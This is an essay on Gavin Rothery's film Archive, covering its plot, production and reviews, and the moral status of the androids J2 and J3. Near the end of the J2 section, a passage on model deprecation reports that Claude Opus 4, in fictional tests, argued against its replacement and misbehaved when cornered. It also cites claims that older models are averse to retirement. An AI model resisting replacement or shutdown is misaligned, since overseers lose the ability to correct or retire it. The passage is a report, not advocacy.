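# Archive (2020), Gavin Rothery's film about androids built to hold a dead wife's mind

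## The story, the making of the film and its reception

*Archive* is a 2020 British science-fiction film, the first feature that Gavin Rothery wrote and directed. Theo James plays George Almore, a roboticist who lives alone at a remote research station in Japan. His official task is to build a human-equivalent AI, one that thinks and feels as a human does, but he privately wants to bring back his wife, Jules (Stacy Martin), who died in a car crash. A company called Archive has stored her mind in a machine that can keep it only for a limited time, and George wants to move her into an android body before that time runs out. Moving or copying a human mind into a machine is called mind uploading, an old idea in science fiction and the philosophy of mind.

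### Plot

Accounts of the film differ on small facts that don't affect the story. Most set it in 2038, including the British Council's entry for *Archive*, but the distributor's synopsis on Apple TV's *Archive* page sets it in 2049. The British Council places the station, codenamed The Garden, near Kyoto, while the *Sight & Sound* review, BFI's *Archive creates a not-so-artificial AI*, places it in Yamanashi prefecture. George's employer appears as both ARM and Artisan Robotics.

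George is two and a half years into a three-year contract. He has to restore a mothballed base and deliver a prototype at the end, and he reports by video call to an impatient superior, Simone (Rhona Mitra). Two robots keep him company. J1 is a lumbering box on legs, without arms or speech, whose mind stopped developing at the level of a five- or six-year-old child. J2, a humanoid with a block for a head, works as George's assistant. She talks, tells lies, listens to records and has dreams. Her mind stopped developing at 15 according to the BFI review, or at 16 according to the plot summary on IMDb. Simone knows only about J1. George at first hides the third prototype, J3, even from the other two.

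The archive unit, a black cabinet in the same building, lets a bereaved relative talk to the dead for a total of up to 200 hours. The signal weakens with time, and when the hours run out the company takes the unit away for burial. George's conversations with Jules are short and go badly. Barry, who runs a website that explains films, transcribes the first, in which Jules cries, tells George "I just can't do this anymore" and hangs up.

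Flashbacks show the marriage. George has signed the couple up with Archive, and Jules is furious at the thought of living in a box after her death. It is unclear whether he stored her mind anyway. According to IMDb, he had already stored both their minds without her consent. In The Cinemaholic's *Archive Ending, Explained*, he gives way and promises to leave her mind alone. Barry guesses that he cancelled her registration and kept his own. The crash happens during a drive on which George tells her he has won the contract in Japan. He is driving, although the car could have driven itself.

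Two men from the Archive company, Vincent Sinclair (Toby Jones) and his associate Melvin, come to inspect the unit. They find its security seal broken, threaten legal action and want to remove the unit. George points out that they are on his employer's property, and they leave. They are right to suspect tampering. George has copied the archived mind out of the unit and fed it into pattern-recognition software. He has built all three robots on the results, so each has something of Jules in her.

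J3 begins as a head, arms and torso with Martin's face, hanging from a harness. George tests her sense of taste and her emotions, and J2, who can see that J3 is better than she is, grows jealous. She starts to sabotage the station's security system, which delays George. Simone sends a risk assessor, Mr Tagg (Peter Ferdinando), who tells George that raiders have attacked two of the company's other sites and stolen their research. Tagg also knows about the attempt to revive Jules, which George had believed was secret. Then J2 fakes a break-in and takes J3. George searches the grounds before finding J3 in the station's storage vault. J3 has worked out that he means to replace her, and she is angry. He tells her the whole plan. *Archive (2020)*, on the film-clip database Kinolab, places this scene at about one hour and two minutes.

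George punishes J2 by putting her on standby. According to MovieDelic's *Archive Ending Explained*, she wakes to find that he has taken her legs for J3. She leaves the station and drowns herself in a lake, a little under eighty minutes into the film. George cannot find the body and buries her belongings instead. J3, now complete and almost indistinguishable from Jules, tries to sleep with him, and he pushes her away. She also tells him she has learned from Jules's memories that Jules was pregnant at the time of the crash. IMDb places this disclosure before J2's death, while MovieDelic places it after.

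The Archive company recovers J2 from the water and so has proof of what George has built. Simone dismisses him, and an armed team sets out to close the station. While George is out cutting the access bridge, the archive unit rings and J3 answers. Jules asks where George is, and J3, in Barry's transcript, replies that she will take care of him "once you're gone". George then has what he takes to be his last conversation with the archived Jules and ends it with "see you soon". J3 understands that the upload will soon put Jules into her body and erase the mind already there. She picks up a gun and refuses, but after a while she gives in and sits in the chair.

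George runs the upload as the team storms the building, and the android, J3, opens her eyes and behaves like Jules. According to IMDb, the transfer has worked, but according to Barry and the blog post *Archive Movie Recommendation and Ending Explanation*, J3 is pretending to be Jules. At that moment the attackers vanish and the station falls silent. The archive unit rings again, and J3 begs George not to answer. He answers and hears Jules, then a small girl, who is his daughter.

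George died in the crash, while Jules survived and had the child. Every call in the film was from her to her dead husband. The station, the robots and the pursuit by two companies were all inside George's own archive, whose time has now run out. Jules and the girl say goodbye to him at the Archive company's premises, where Sinclair and Melvin stand by as ordinary employees, and then leave. Viewers disagree about how much of the preceding story still holds after this disclosure.

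### How the film came about

Rothery worked as a designer before he became a director. He had worked in video games since 1996, and for ten years he shared a London flat with Duncan Jones while they tried to get a science-fiction film made. The result was *Moon* (2009), which Jones directed, about a man who works alone at a mine on the Moon. The trade site Below the Line lists Rothery as the film's conceptual designer, graphic designer and visual effects supervisor, and Empire's *Theo James Starring In Archive* also credits him with some stunt doubling.

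Rothery also learned a production method on *Moon*. In *Gavin Rothery*, an interview with Andrew Dex, he recalled that the film's whole budget was just under £2.5 million, while the cheapest quote for digital effects alone was £9.5 million. The production instead built miniature vehicles for about £70,000, along with one physical set where the camera could go anywhere. He said he took the same approach with *Archive*.

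The story dates from 2011, when both of Rothery's computers failed on the same weekend and he began to imagine an AI that wants to die as soon as it wakes. He had the plot within a couple of months. The script took far longer, because he had never written one and assumed he should explain the story to a professional writer. He told Derek Anderson (2020), in *Q&A*, that he spent four years (four or five, he told Dex) trying this with other writers, and that each attempt took him further from what he wanted. He finally wrote a rough draft as a guide for somebody else, and that draft became the script.

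Rothery first pictured George Clooney in the lead and named the character after him. Theo James joined in 2016, after a lunch with Rothery and the producer Philip Herd. Rothery credits James with making the film possible, because the producers could raise money and book dates once a known actor was attached. James also became a producer. The sales company Independent, which had also handled *Moon*, took the project to Cannes in 2017. Stacy Martin joined in October 2018, shortly before the shoot.

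The production also chose its location for financial reasons, settling on Hungary after considering five countries. The large streaming companies had filled the proper studios there with standing sets, so Rothery's crew worked in an unheated warehouse an hour outside Budapest, at ten degrees below zero. Martin later told him that during the crash scene the fake blood had frozen her hand to the front of the car. Rothery told Anderson that the shoot took 28 days. Below the Line reports eight weeks of building followed by a six-week shoot, which is about 28 working days. Rothery then spent three days in Norway filming landscapes with a drone.

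Rothery shot nearly all the indoor scenes on one large connected set, which he described to Dex as painted wood with vinyl graphics stuck on. He added lights and screens to make it seem powered, and the big sliding doors that the budget of *Moon* had not allowed. The budget covered lighting for only the part of the set in use, so the corridors behind the actors fade into darkness. The film's loneliness comes partly from this lack of money, but Rothery also wanted it. He told Dex that he loves the melancholy of older films such as *Silent Running* (1972), in which a man tends a greenhouse in space with robots for company.

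J1 and J2 are costumes with performers inside, which surprised several of the journalists who interviewed Rothery, as he told Kevin Lee (2020) in *SXSW 2020*. Timea Maday Kinga, a former Cirque du Soleil performer, wore the J2 suit, which weighed about three times as much as she did, and Martin supplied the voice. Martin's make-up as J3 took four and a half hours to put on. Rothery did some effects shots himself at home, and he said the film came in on schedule and under budget.

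### Release, scores and box office

*Archive* was due to premiere at South by Southwest (SXSW) in Austin, Texas, in March 2020, but the city cancelled the festival because of COVID-19. Vertical Entertainment then bought the North American rights, as Dread Central's *Theo James’ SXSW Horror/Sci-Fi ARCHIVE to be Released in July* reported, and released the film on 10 July 2020 on demand, through virtual cinema screenings and in a few physical cinemas. For the United Kingdom, Bloody Flicks' *Release date announced for ‘Archive’* (2020) gave a cinema date of 15 January 2021 and a digital date of 18 January. The BFI review mentions only the digital date, which is now usually given as the British release date. A British disc followed on 12 July 2021, according to *Archive Blu-ray* (2021).

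*Archive* took in about $243,000 in ticket sales, and its Rotten Tomatoes page lists $118,700 of that as coming from the United States. Ticket sales are a poor measure of the film's audience because most people could watch it only at home. It won the BEN Award for best feature film at the B3 Biennial of the Moving Image in October 2020, and the credits page *ARCHIVE* also lists a nomination at the Sitges festival in Spain.

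Archive's scores on Rotten Tomatoes and Metacritic can fairly be described as good but not outstanding. In 2026 it had 78% on Rotten Tomatoes, where 29 of 37 critics' reviews were favourable, and 68% from more than 500 viewer ratings. Its Metacritic score is 67 out of 100, an average of critics' marks that gives some publications more weight than others. The score is based on six reviews, which IMDb reproduces. Film Threat gave the film 100, and the other five marks range from 60 (Variety) to 76 (Polygon). A plain average of the six would be 72, so Metacritic's weighting has reduced the effect of Film Threat's mark.

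Critics mainly praised the film's look. John DeFore in The Hollywood Reporter admired the design and also thought that Rothery handled the human side well. In Review Online's reviewer thought *Archive* looked better than many expensive productions but disliked nearly everything else about it. Critics disagreed about James. Several found him persuasive, but Kristy Puchko (2020), in *'Archive' Snatches From 'Ex Machina,' 'Black Mirror,' And 'Moon'*, thought him duller than the sets and preferred the robots.

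### Borrowed parts

The most common complaint about the film is that it is unoriginal. Judging from the trailer alone, Andrew Liptak (2020) wrote that the return of a dead loved one and the robot that yearns to be something else are both well-worn plots. The reviewer for In Review Online called the finished film a pastiche of four decades of science fiction. Critics who liked the film also noted its similarities to earlier work. Puchko traced the archive to "Be Right Back", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a widow has a bot made from her partner's social media posts, and the recluse with his female androids to Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014). The BFI reviewer also mentioned *Blade Runner* (1982) and *The Machine* (2013).

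*Archive* borrows most from *Moon*. In both films the hero is close to the end of a three-year contract, alone at a remote post with a machine for company, and learns that he is a copy of the man he thought he was. Rothery has some claim to this material, since by his account he and Jones worked out *Moon* together in their flat. That may excuse the borrowing, but anyone who has seen *Moon* will already know a good part of *Archive*.

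Rothery answers that he used the familiar elements to mislead viewers. In The Movie Elite's *Interview With 'Archive' Director Gavin Rothery*, he explained that he had done the same thing on *Moon*. He gave the robot GERTY a single light like that of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so that viewers would expect GERTY to turn on the hero and the story could then go elsewhere. *Archive* uses familiar tropes throughout to make viewers think they know what is coming, which hides one fact about George. Rothery told Dex that he had planned the ending from the start, which supports this explanation.

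The film's misdirection depends on the ending being worth the wait. Puchko found the finale frustrating at first and then "pretty damn fantastic". *ARCHIVE Collects Underdeveloped Sci-Fi Ideas and Themes* (Screen Anarchy, 2020) calls the twist unnecessary and damaging to the themes before it, and treats the film's familiar parts as merely familiar. Misdirection also doesn't work on viewers who stop watching early, and three of those who posted on Rotten Tomatoes in February 2026 had given up before the end out of boredom.

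In *Film review – Archive*, the critic and novelist Kim Newman (2021) defends the film for more than its twist. He too sees the debts to Jones and Garland, and describes the film as an apparent retread with another story inside it. But he counts its resemblance to other recent science-fiction films as one of its strengths, because it gives "a real sense of being a contributor to an evolving sub-genre". On this view, *Archive* takes up a problem set by earlier films, much as a new ghost story does, and should be judged by what it adds. For Newman, it adds the relationship between George and the machines he has made to replace his wife, some of which, Newman suggests, might be human, "though not quite fully".

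## J2, the prototype that is replaced

J2 is George's most capable machine until J3 comes along, and Kim Newman's description of his machines as human "though not quite fully" fits her best. She assists George, plays her records and watches television. The BFI review calls her empathetic and notes her love for J1, her "sister". She tells George about a dream in which the two of them are driving in a car. George speaks to her sternly, in a tone Puchko compares to a military father's.

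### What J2 wants and what she does

J2 wants George to care about her as he did before he started on J3. According to Puchko, she begs him to improve her so that he will love her again. This request threatens nobody and is worth distinguishing from what she does when he doesn't grant it.

George could have treated J2 better from the start. He hid J3, so J2 met her successor as someone he had kept secret from her. He also neglected his promises to the earlier robots. When J3 first meets J1, she reaches out to shake hands, but J1 has no arms, and George mumbles that he will build her some one day. He had less to offer J2, since he didn't know how to take her mind past adolescence, but if he had built J1's arms, J2 would have seen that he still looked after a robot once he had learned what he needed from it. The horror reviewer E.C. McMullen Jr. thinks George has a vague plan to keep all three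 as a kind of family, but if so, he never convinces J2 of it.

J2 then turns to sabotage. Puchko thinks she does it for attention, while Barry thinks she is trying to get rid of J3. J2's kidnapping of J3 fits Puchko's reading better. J3 has no legs at this point and could hardly have defended herself, yet J2 leaves her in the storage vault, where George finds her angry but intact. J2 seems to want J3 out of the way, and perhaps wants George to come looking, but she doesn't try to destroy J3. Her sabotage is still dangerous, because she has been disabling the system that protects the station while raiders are about. George has good reason to stop her, and putting her on standby is a fairly mild way to do it.

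George's treatment of J2 while she is off is much harder to defend. Barry agrees with MovieDelic that he takes her legs for J3, but Looper's *The Ending Of Archive Explained* mentions only that he gives J2 new legs, which she dislikes because she is upset that he wants to change her. The accounts are compatible if George took the old pair and fitted a substitute, which would also explain how J2 can walk to the lake afterwards. On that reading he doesn't leave her disabled, but he still alters her body without asking, for the benefit of the rival she fears, and the station's security didn't require it. He could have asked her first, or built J3 another pair and finished later. He was short of time, but that pressure came from his plan for Jules, in which J2 had no say.

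J2 then leaves the station and walks into the lake. Kinolab's clip of the drowning lasts three minutes and twenty seconds, which is long for a supporting character. MovieDelic and Barry both attribute her death to abandonment, with the legs as the final blow. The Cinemaholic suspects a cause beyond jealousy, and suggests that J2 may have finished her dream about the car and realised that nothing around her was real. The other accounts ignore the dream, but J2's treatment at the station explains her death well enough without it. George had a last chance to intervene when she woke up. He knew that she was unstable and had just given her a new grievance, but he let her leave alone.

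### From a machine that wants to die to a story about replacement

J2's death is what remains of the idea that started the film. The idea came from a computer failure, which Eric Francisco's *The best sci-fi movie of 2020 was inspired by a computer meltdown* dates to October 2011, when Rothery was working for a London advertising agency. Rothery gave the fullest account to The Movie Elite. He had set aside a weekend to tidy his flat and was pleased to own two working computers, because having a spare made him feel safe as a freelancer. The failure, probably a power fault, corrupted the hard drives of both. One drive held the only copy of his design work for *Moon*, and he had to pay a professional to recover the data.

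It was a Sunday and he could do nothing about it, so he went on tidying and sulking. It felt to him as if the computers had done it out of spite, and he kept thinking about "spiteful machines wanting to die". That idea became the AI that wants to die. In the first version of the story, its builder has to keep it alive long enough to ask why.

In that version the AI wants to die because it understands what it is. J2, by contrast, has been awake for a long time, enjoys things, and shows no wish to die until George has taken her legs and moved on to J3. She can bear being a machine, so the finished film gives a more ordinary answer to Rothery's question, which is that she wants to die because George no longer needs her.

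Rothery chose love and death as his themes because everybody has some experience of them. "I set out to write a story about love," he told Francisco. "What I actually created is about replacement." Lee asked him about an exchange in which one character describes the next machine as different and another corrects this to "not different but better". Rothery replied that the fear of replacement came out by accident as he wrote, and that it is probably everyone's big fear.

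George treats J2 so badly because of his devotion to Jules, which would be his best quality in a simpler film. He loves one particular woman, and someone who loves in that way shouldn't accept a substitute. But he can only build substitutes, and he judges each of them by how close she comes to Jules. In Dread Central's *Director Gavin Rothery Talks ARCHIVE*, Rothery described the result as a family made of "versions of the ghost of his dead wife". Each time George succeeds, the previous daughter becomes redundant.

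### Sympathy for a machine without a face

J2 has no eyes or mouth, and her block of a head cannot change expression. GERTY in *Moon* had a small screen that showed simple cartoon faces, and Rothery told The Movie Elite that he wanted to take even that away and see how far he could go without it. When the interviewer, Annette Kellerman, told him that she had cried over J2, he explained how he had achieved that effect.

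Most of J2's performance, he said, comes from Theo James. In their scenes together, the camera shows George reacting, then J2's blank head, and the audience attributes to her the feeling it saw in his face. Steven Price's music suggests what that feeling is, and Adam Biskupski's editing controls how long viewers look. Rothery was confident that the method would work because he had seen it in *Cast Away* (2000), in which Tom Hanks plays a man stranded on an island who befriends a volleyball called Wilson. The audience cares when the ball floats away, even though Hanks has done all the acting.

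Rothery probably gives James too much of the credit. Puchko found James dull but thought J2 gave the strongest performance in the film. If J2 only reflected James, Puchko should have found her dull too. Puchko points to J2's body and voice, citing a lowered head, a shocked stumble and a wounded plea. Timea Maday Kinga performed the movements inside the suit. Stacy Martin recorded the voice after the shoot and worked out with Rothery how to make it sound like a teenager's.

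Rothery had also long preferred robots with people inside them, and told Empire that no computer-generated robot had ever made him feel what R2-D2 and C-3PO did. Using costumes made the shoot harder, because he had only one copy of each and worried constantly that a performer would fall. He had wanted women in all the suits, since the robots are female, but the J1 costume was so stiff that only Chris Schubert, who had built it, could walk in it.

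All this shows how little people need to see feelings in a machine. The best example is Martin, who had read the script and knew that J2 was a costume with her own voice added, but still cried at the shot of J2 standing in front of the lake. In Metro Philadelphia's *Stacy Martin on how Archive provokes audiences to feel empathy*, she recalls asking herself, "why am I getting so emotionally affected by a robot?" Rothery likewise took a power fault for spite in 2011, although he had built computers himself.

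For the same reason, viewers' tears are poor evidence that a machine like J2 would feel anything. *Cast Away* uses much of the same technique to make viewers care about a volleyball, which has no feelings. Someone who shared the station with J2 would hear no music and see no well-timed cuts to George's face, so they would have to judge by what she does. She lies to protect a plan, asks for things, looks after J1 and gives up her existence when she has lost what she cared about. These actions are better evidence than viewers' tears, but they aren't conclusive, because George built J2's mind from a recording of Jules's. J2 might act like a jealous and grieving woman whether or not she felt jealousy or grief.

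The opposite mistake is possible too. George lives with J2 and has good reason to take her seriously, since his employer is paying him to build a human-equivalent AI. He hears her complaints and sees what she does, but he keeps working on J3. Viewers lose nothing by crying over J2, whereas taking her seriously would have required George to give up time he wanted for Jules.

### Rival, child or old model

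J2's jealousy can be criticized as sexist. George's prototypes become slimmer and prettier as they improve, and the middle one turns on the prettiest. The film could have given J2 better reasons to rebel, since George has interfered with the mind of a wife who hated the idea of being archived and plans to erase a robot who has a mind of her own. Instead J2 acts out of insecurity, and the film repeats an old pattern in which women fight each other over a man and destroy themselves to prove their love. It is also odd that George calls the robots sisters when he made all of them out of his wife.

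Rothery told Dex that George did the bare minimum on the bodies of J1 and J2 because he needed them only to develop the brains. He was saving his engineering effort for J3, who had to look real. This makes sense within the plot as an answer to the complaint about looks, but it doesn't explain why J2 has to be jealous.

Several critics see her mainly as a child. The BFI reviewer compares J1 and J2 to the children George never had with Jules. David Grossman, in *You need to watch the best indie sci-fi movie on Amazon Prime*, calls George an inattentive parent who fails J2 "again and again", and points out that she is right to think he is building her replacement. Rothery told Dex that he wrote the characters as a family first and made them robots afterwards, which supports this reading. Most of what J2 does would also suit a neglected son of 15, who might well sulk and hide the new favourite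 without anyone calling it a story about women fighting over a man.

This reading answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Puchko, who also describes the robots as daughters, suspects that J2 has a crush on her "dad". McMullen goes further and reads J2's love as romantic, because her mind is a copy of Jules's and Jules loves George. According to the distributor's synopsis on Microsoft's store page, each prototype develops her own love for George. If J2 is partly a daughter and partly a wife, calling her a child makes her story more uncomfortable. Rothery could have kept the neglect without giving J2 a crush.

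Screen Anarchy's reviewer disliked the film but saw in J2's fate the makings of a better one, about a self-aware robot whose makers have discovered "the next best, shiny thing". This reading best explains why George takes J2's legs to give to J3. That act doesn't fit a story about a neglectful father or a man with two women in his life, but engineers often strip old machines for parts. In this reading, George is also to blame. J2 loves J1 and doesn't damage J3, and the worst injury in her story is the one George inflicts on her at his workbench. The way J2 expresses her fear does follow the sexist pattern, but she is right to fear being replaced, and would be even if none of the robots were female.

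AI companies now routinely retire old models, and at least one worries about the effect on the models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences when it retires them, though not to act on the answers. It made these commitments partly for safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue against its replacement by ethical means but misbehaved when given no other option, much as J2 begs first and sabotages later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, judged that these steps went beyond anything at other AI labs. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that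 Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a place to publish essays, without promising the same for others. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, still objects that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement, and suspects that newer ones mind less only because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. The likeness to J2 is limited, because a retired model that nobody is running doesn't watch its successor take its place, and Anthropic keeps its weights whole instead of using them for parts. J2 suffers because she stays switched on and sees George lose interest in her, and a promise to preserve her mind would not have prevented that. The film also presents her distress as real, whereas Anthropic is unsure whether its models have moral status and warns that the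 interview setting can bias their answers.

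## J3, the android that is to be overwritten

George gives J3 all the attention that J2 lost, but he does so because he wants her body for Jules. He plans to overwrite J3's mind with Jules's. As J3 becomes more human, she suits this plan better and has more to lose from it.

### Screams, a puppy and a sandwich

J3 has no legs for more than half of the film. Martin played those scenes in green trousers, a simple effects trick that Rothery described to Dread Central. Waking up seems to hurt J3. The reviewer for the film site Moria describes a torso that screams in pain each time George tries to activate it. Turner (2020), in *Archive review*, thinks the trauma comes from J3's mind making complex connections very fast.

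About half an hour in, George tests J3's sense of taste and her emotions. According to Yarlagadda, in *The darkest sci-fi movie on Amazon Prime reveals a controversial robotics debate*, he checks his prototypes for empathy with a video game about playing with a puppy. The puppy isn't real, so J3 can't help or harm it, and George only wants to see how she responds. A machine that can feel for a puppy may also be one that George can wrong, but he uses the result only to judge whether J3 is fit to hold Jules.

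The tests continue after J3 learns what they are for. Kinolab has a clip of George telling her everything about his plans, and another, about ten minutes later, of her trying a simulated sandwich. In effect, she is helping him check that Jules will be able to taste food.

Martin told The Irish News (2021) that the restrictive costume helped her, because J3 struggles with who she is and has to learn how to move and even breathe. The prosthetics left Martin little but her eyes to act with, and Rothery told Dex that her blank stare unnerved the crew. Turner's one complaint is that J3 always looks like a woman dressed as a robot. Martin's face gives J3 an unfair advantage over J2, who had to win the audience's sympathy without one, and it shouldn't count as evidence that J3 feels anything.

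### How old is an android?

George tells J3 that all his robots are attempts at a human-equivalent AI. He compares them with brain scans of humans at different ages to show how far each has come. Yarlagadda asked two academics about the film's science: Sven Nyholm, a philosopher then at Utrecht University, and Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University who studies how to govern AI. Neither accepted the comparison with human ages. Nyholm called it "fairly unrealistic" to equate an AI system with a five-year-old, because such systems work very differently from human bodies. Unlike any child, an AI system might be superb at the board game Go and hopeless at everything else.

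They also questioned the goal. Nyholm asked in what way the machine is supposed to be equivalent. Zhang's research defines human-level AI as machines that do at least 90 per cent of tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. George never tests J3 this way. He wants a machine that feels as Jules did, and a machine could meet Zhang's definition without feeling anything, or feel a great deal and be bad at most jobs.

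The film does explain the androids' ages. Kim Newman, in *Film review*, attributes them to George's partial mapping of Jules, which produced a toddler the first time and a sulky teenager the second. But a partial copy of an adult would more likely be an adult with gaps, since a woman who loses half her memories doesn't turn into a girl of 15.

Both academics were speaking in about 2022, when a Google chatbot had reportedly declared itself sentient, and some of their remarks are now out of date. Nyholm thought that AI might mimic people in a narrow set of situations, and said that most researchers worked on much narrower topics than matching humans. By late 2026, one general-purpose model can write software, solve open problems in mathematics and talk about nearly anything, and several of the largest AI companies openly aim to match or surpass people at most work. The objection to describing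 AI in terms of human ages has held up much better, because a model that can prove new theorems but has never had a body to look after doesn't match any stage of human childhood or adulthood.

### Jules's ghost

Rothery made J3 completely white because he wanted her to look like a ghost. "She's not his wife, she's not the same person," he told Dread Central. "She's her ghost."

Rothery rules out the idea that J3 is slowly turning into Jules, although The Cinemaholic describes her gaining more of Jules's memories every day, and with them Jules's tastes and love for George. The scene in which J3 answers the archive unit and talks to Jules also rules it out, because the two want different things. J3 is looking forward to having George to herself once Jules is gone. This matters because J3 might lose very little by being overwritten if she were already becoming Jules. Barry's comparison of her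 to a clone with her own sense of self seems right. "Ghost" undersells her because it suggests only what remains of somebody else, and J3 has her own plans.

The film gives J3 little time to explain her wishes. The Young Folks complained that after all the effort of building J3, very little of the story follows her as she comes to terms with being both J3 and the remnants of Jules. The criticism is fair, because the film shows George's wishes in flashbacks but reveals J3's mainly when she is trying to stop him.

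### Does J3 count?

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition of moral status, under which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. They discuss two common grounds for moral status: sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, and sapience, which covers abilities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. J3 argues with George about whether he should erase her, so she has a good claim to sapience, but it is harder to establish whether she feels anything.

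In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher proposes settling such cases by what he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being widely agreed to have significant moral status, people should grant the robot the same status. He also holds that robots can behave this way, and concludes that it can be right to grant a robot significant moral status.

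Danaher argues that people who accept behavior as evidence of pain in humans and animals should accept it from machines too. Nobody can observe another person's pain directly, so everyone infers it from what the person does. People could stop relying on behavior for humans and animals, but any replacement would also have to be observable, and a robot might show that as well. Danaher doesn't deny that inner experience exists, or even that it is what ultimately matters, but he applies his argument even to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a human but has no experiences. Since no one could tell the difference, he thinks people should treat it as they treat anyone else.

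J3 does well by this standard. She screams when she wakes, fears being erased, gets angry at the man responsible and tries several ways to stop him. Danaher also counts observable brain activity as behaviour, so George's scans would be further evidence in her favour, whatever age they indicate. One duty Danaher says people might owe to robots is not to erase their memories without an overriding moral justification.

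Danaher argues that a being's purpose doesn't cancel its moral status, which would apply to J3 even if George made it to be overwritten. People who believe that God made humans to worship him, for example, don't conclude that humans may be mistreated. Ownership doesn't justify overwriting J3 either, whether the owner is George or his employer. People once owned other people, and the right response was to abolish that ownership.

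Deception is a more awkward subject in J3's case because she does deceive people. On some readings of the ending, she pretends to be Jules after the upload. Danaher accepts that a robot could fake pain, but thinks only further behaviour could expose the pretence, as when a friend who limped into your office goes running the next day. J3's pretending to be Jules would be a lie about who she is, told to stay alive, and it gives no reason to think her fear was fake.

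Nyholm, who commented on drafts of Danaher's article, is less sure of its conclusion. He told Yarlagadda that creating robots that behave as humans do is a big "if", and he also doubts that behaviour would be enough. Danaher quotes earlier work in which Nyholm and Frank held that what goes on "on the inside" matters greatly. Nyholm finds it hard to see how a system without a brain or nervous system like an animal's could have feelings like ours. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism (2020)* gives a more exact version of this worry. Behaviour supports a belief in feelings only when feelings are the best explanation of it, and what a robot is made of, and how that relates to human biology, can help to decide what the best explanation is. We know that a yelping dog has nerves much like ours, but a robot might yelp only because an engineer wanted it to.

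J3's origin in a human mind partly answers this. George built her from patterns in Jules's mind rather than from a list of human reactions to perform, so if those patterns preserve the way Jules's brain produced fear, J3 may be afraid for the same reason Jules would be. That would make her a poor example of a system without a human-like brain. But George worked from a recording made for conversation, which may hold only what Jules needs to sound like herself. J3 could then have inherited Jules's way of talking about fear without the fear. And if feelings depend on living tissue, with its hormones and heartbeat, no recording could supply them.

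Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination doesn't settle that last point. It holds that two beings who function alike and have the same experiences count equally, even if one is made of silicon and the other of flesh. They compare denying this to racism. A companion principle treats differences in how beings came into existence the same way, so calling the robots' emotions "artificial constructs", as the BFI review does, isn't enough to discount them. But both principles assume that the two beings have the same experiences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say outright that the substrate principle doesn't imply that a digital computer could be conscious, so Nyholm could accept it and still doubt that J3 feels anything.

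George, however, can't consistently share Nyholm's doubt, because he wants Jules to live in J3's body and surely wants her to feel something there. If a machine like J3 can't feel, he will be erasing J3 to make a puppet of his wife. If it can, J3 has about as good a claim to feelings as the Jules he hopes to install, since J3's mind already runs on that machine and comes from the same woman. He could insist that the hardware can feel but that J3's particular mind doesn't, but then he would have to explain what he left out when he built her.

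Outside the film, the question has become less hypothetical. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that AI systems were widely agreed to have no moral status, and that people could copy or delete programs as they pleased, as far as the programs themselves were concerned. By 2025 Anthropic was preserving its retired models, partly because it was no longer sure that they lacked moral status. Today's chatbots are a harder case for Danaher than J3 is. They learned to sound human from enormous amounts of human writing, which could explain why they talk about feelings whether or not they have any.

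### Three options

Suppose, then, that J3 probably counts. George could leave her as she is, overwrite her, or build a fourth body for Jules.

If George leaves J3 alone, she keeps her life and perhaps the company of the man she loves. Jules's remaining hours run out, and George loses her again while her double lives in his house. How much Jules loses depends on what the archive unit holds and on what she wants. She was furious at the thought of living in a box, and George shouldn't assume she would like an android body any better.

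Overwriting J3 erases her mind. If the transfer works, George gets his wife back and Jules gets a new life, which she may not want. If it fails, he could lose both Jules and J3. He has already copied one mind out of a machine, so he could at least have tried to save J3's first, which would have left some chance of reviving her later.

According to MovieDelic, J3 asks whether there will ever be a J4, and George dismisses the idea because he thinks a recreation of his wife is all he needs. This third option seems the obvious answer, since a fourth body would let J3 live and give Jules somewhere to go, and George would only have to work longer. His excuse is that he is short of time, because three prototypes have taken him over two years and the archive is fading.

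J4 has a deeper problem, however. George can't use J3's brain until it has developed enough to run an adult mind, and by then it already has a mind of its own. Barry notes that George means to erase J3 only once she can operate independently. A J4 built the same way would also wake up screaming, learn to like the puppy and ask about its replacement. The third option helps only if George can make a brain that is ready for Jules without another mind developing in it first, and nothing in his work so far suggests that he can.

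Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, distinguishes actual beings from potential ones, who will never exist unless somebody creates them. George wrongs nobody if he never switches J4 on. Before J3's first scream, he could likewise have given up the plan without harming her. Once she is awake, she is somebody with interests of her own, and continuing the plan harms mainly her.

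By the time the armed team sets out, George can no longer build anything, so he must choose between the first two options. He should leave J3 alone, even though he believes he is saving his wife and might be tempted by Danaher's exception for an overriding justification. Hardly anyone would let a surgeon erase a healthy woman's mind to give her body to a dying woman the surgeon loved. J3's debt to Jules doesn't change this, because George took the patterns from Jules's mind and J3 had no say in what he made her from.

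### Sitting down in the chair

J3 resists being overwritten, and *Archive Movie Recommendation and Ending Explanation* treats her climbing into George's bed as a first attempt to change his mind. She then hides Jules's call from him and refuses the upload at gunpoint before sitting down in the chair. Barry thinks she has realised by then that George is dead and fading, and agrees to be erased so that he can die believing he is happily reunited with Jules. In Looper's account, she questions whether his plan is right and what she is worth before she allows the upload. The Cinemaholic believes that she only pretends to surrender.

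If J3 means it when she agrees to be overwritten, her agreement is arguably consent. She knows what the upload will do to her and can reason about it as well as George can. Most importantly, she has the gun, so she has a better chance of stopping George than most people who give in to pressure have of stopping the person pressuring them.

But she has very little to gain by using it. The team outside is coming to close the station, and the best she can hope for afterwards is probably to be kept as a confiscated prototype. George is the only human she has really known, and he has told her he would rather have someone else. Even her wish to please him is partly his doing, because it came with the memories he put into her. Although George counts her as an adult, she has been awake for only a small part of his three-year contract and has never lived outside the station.

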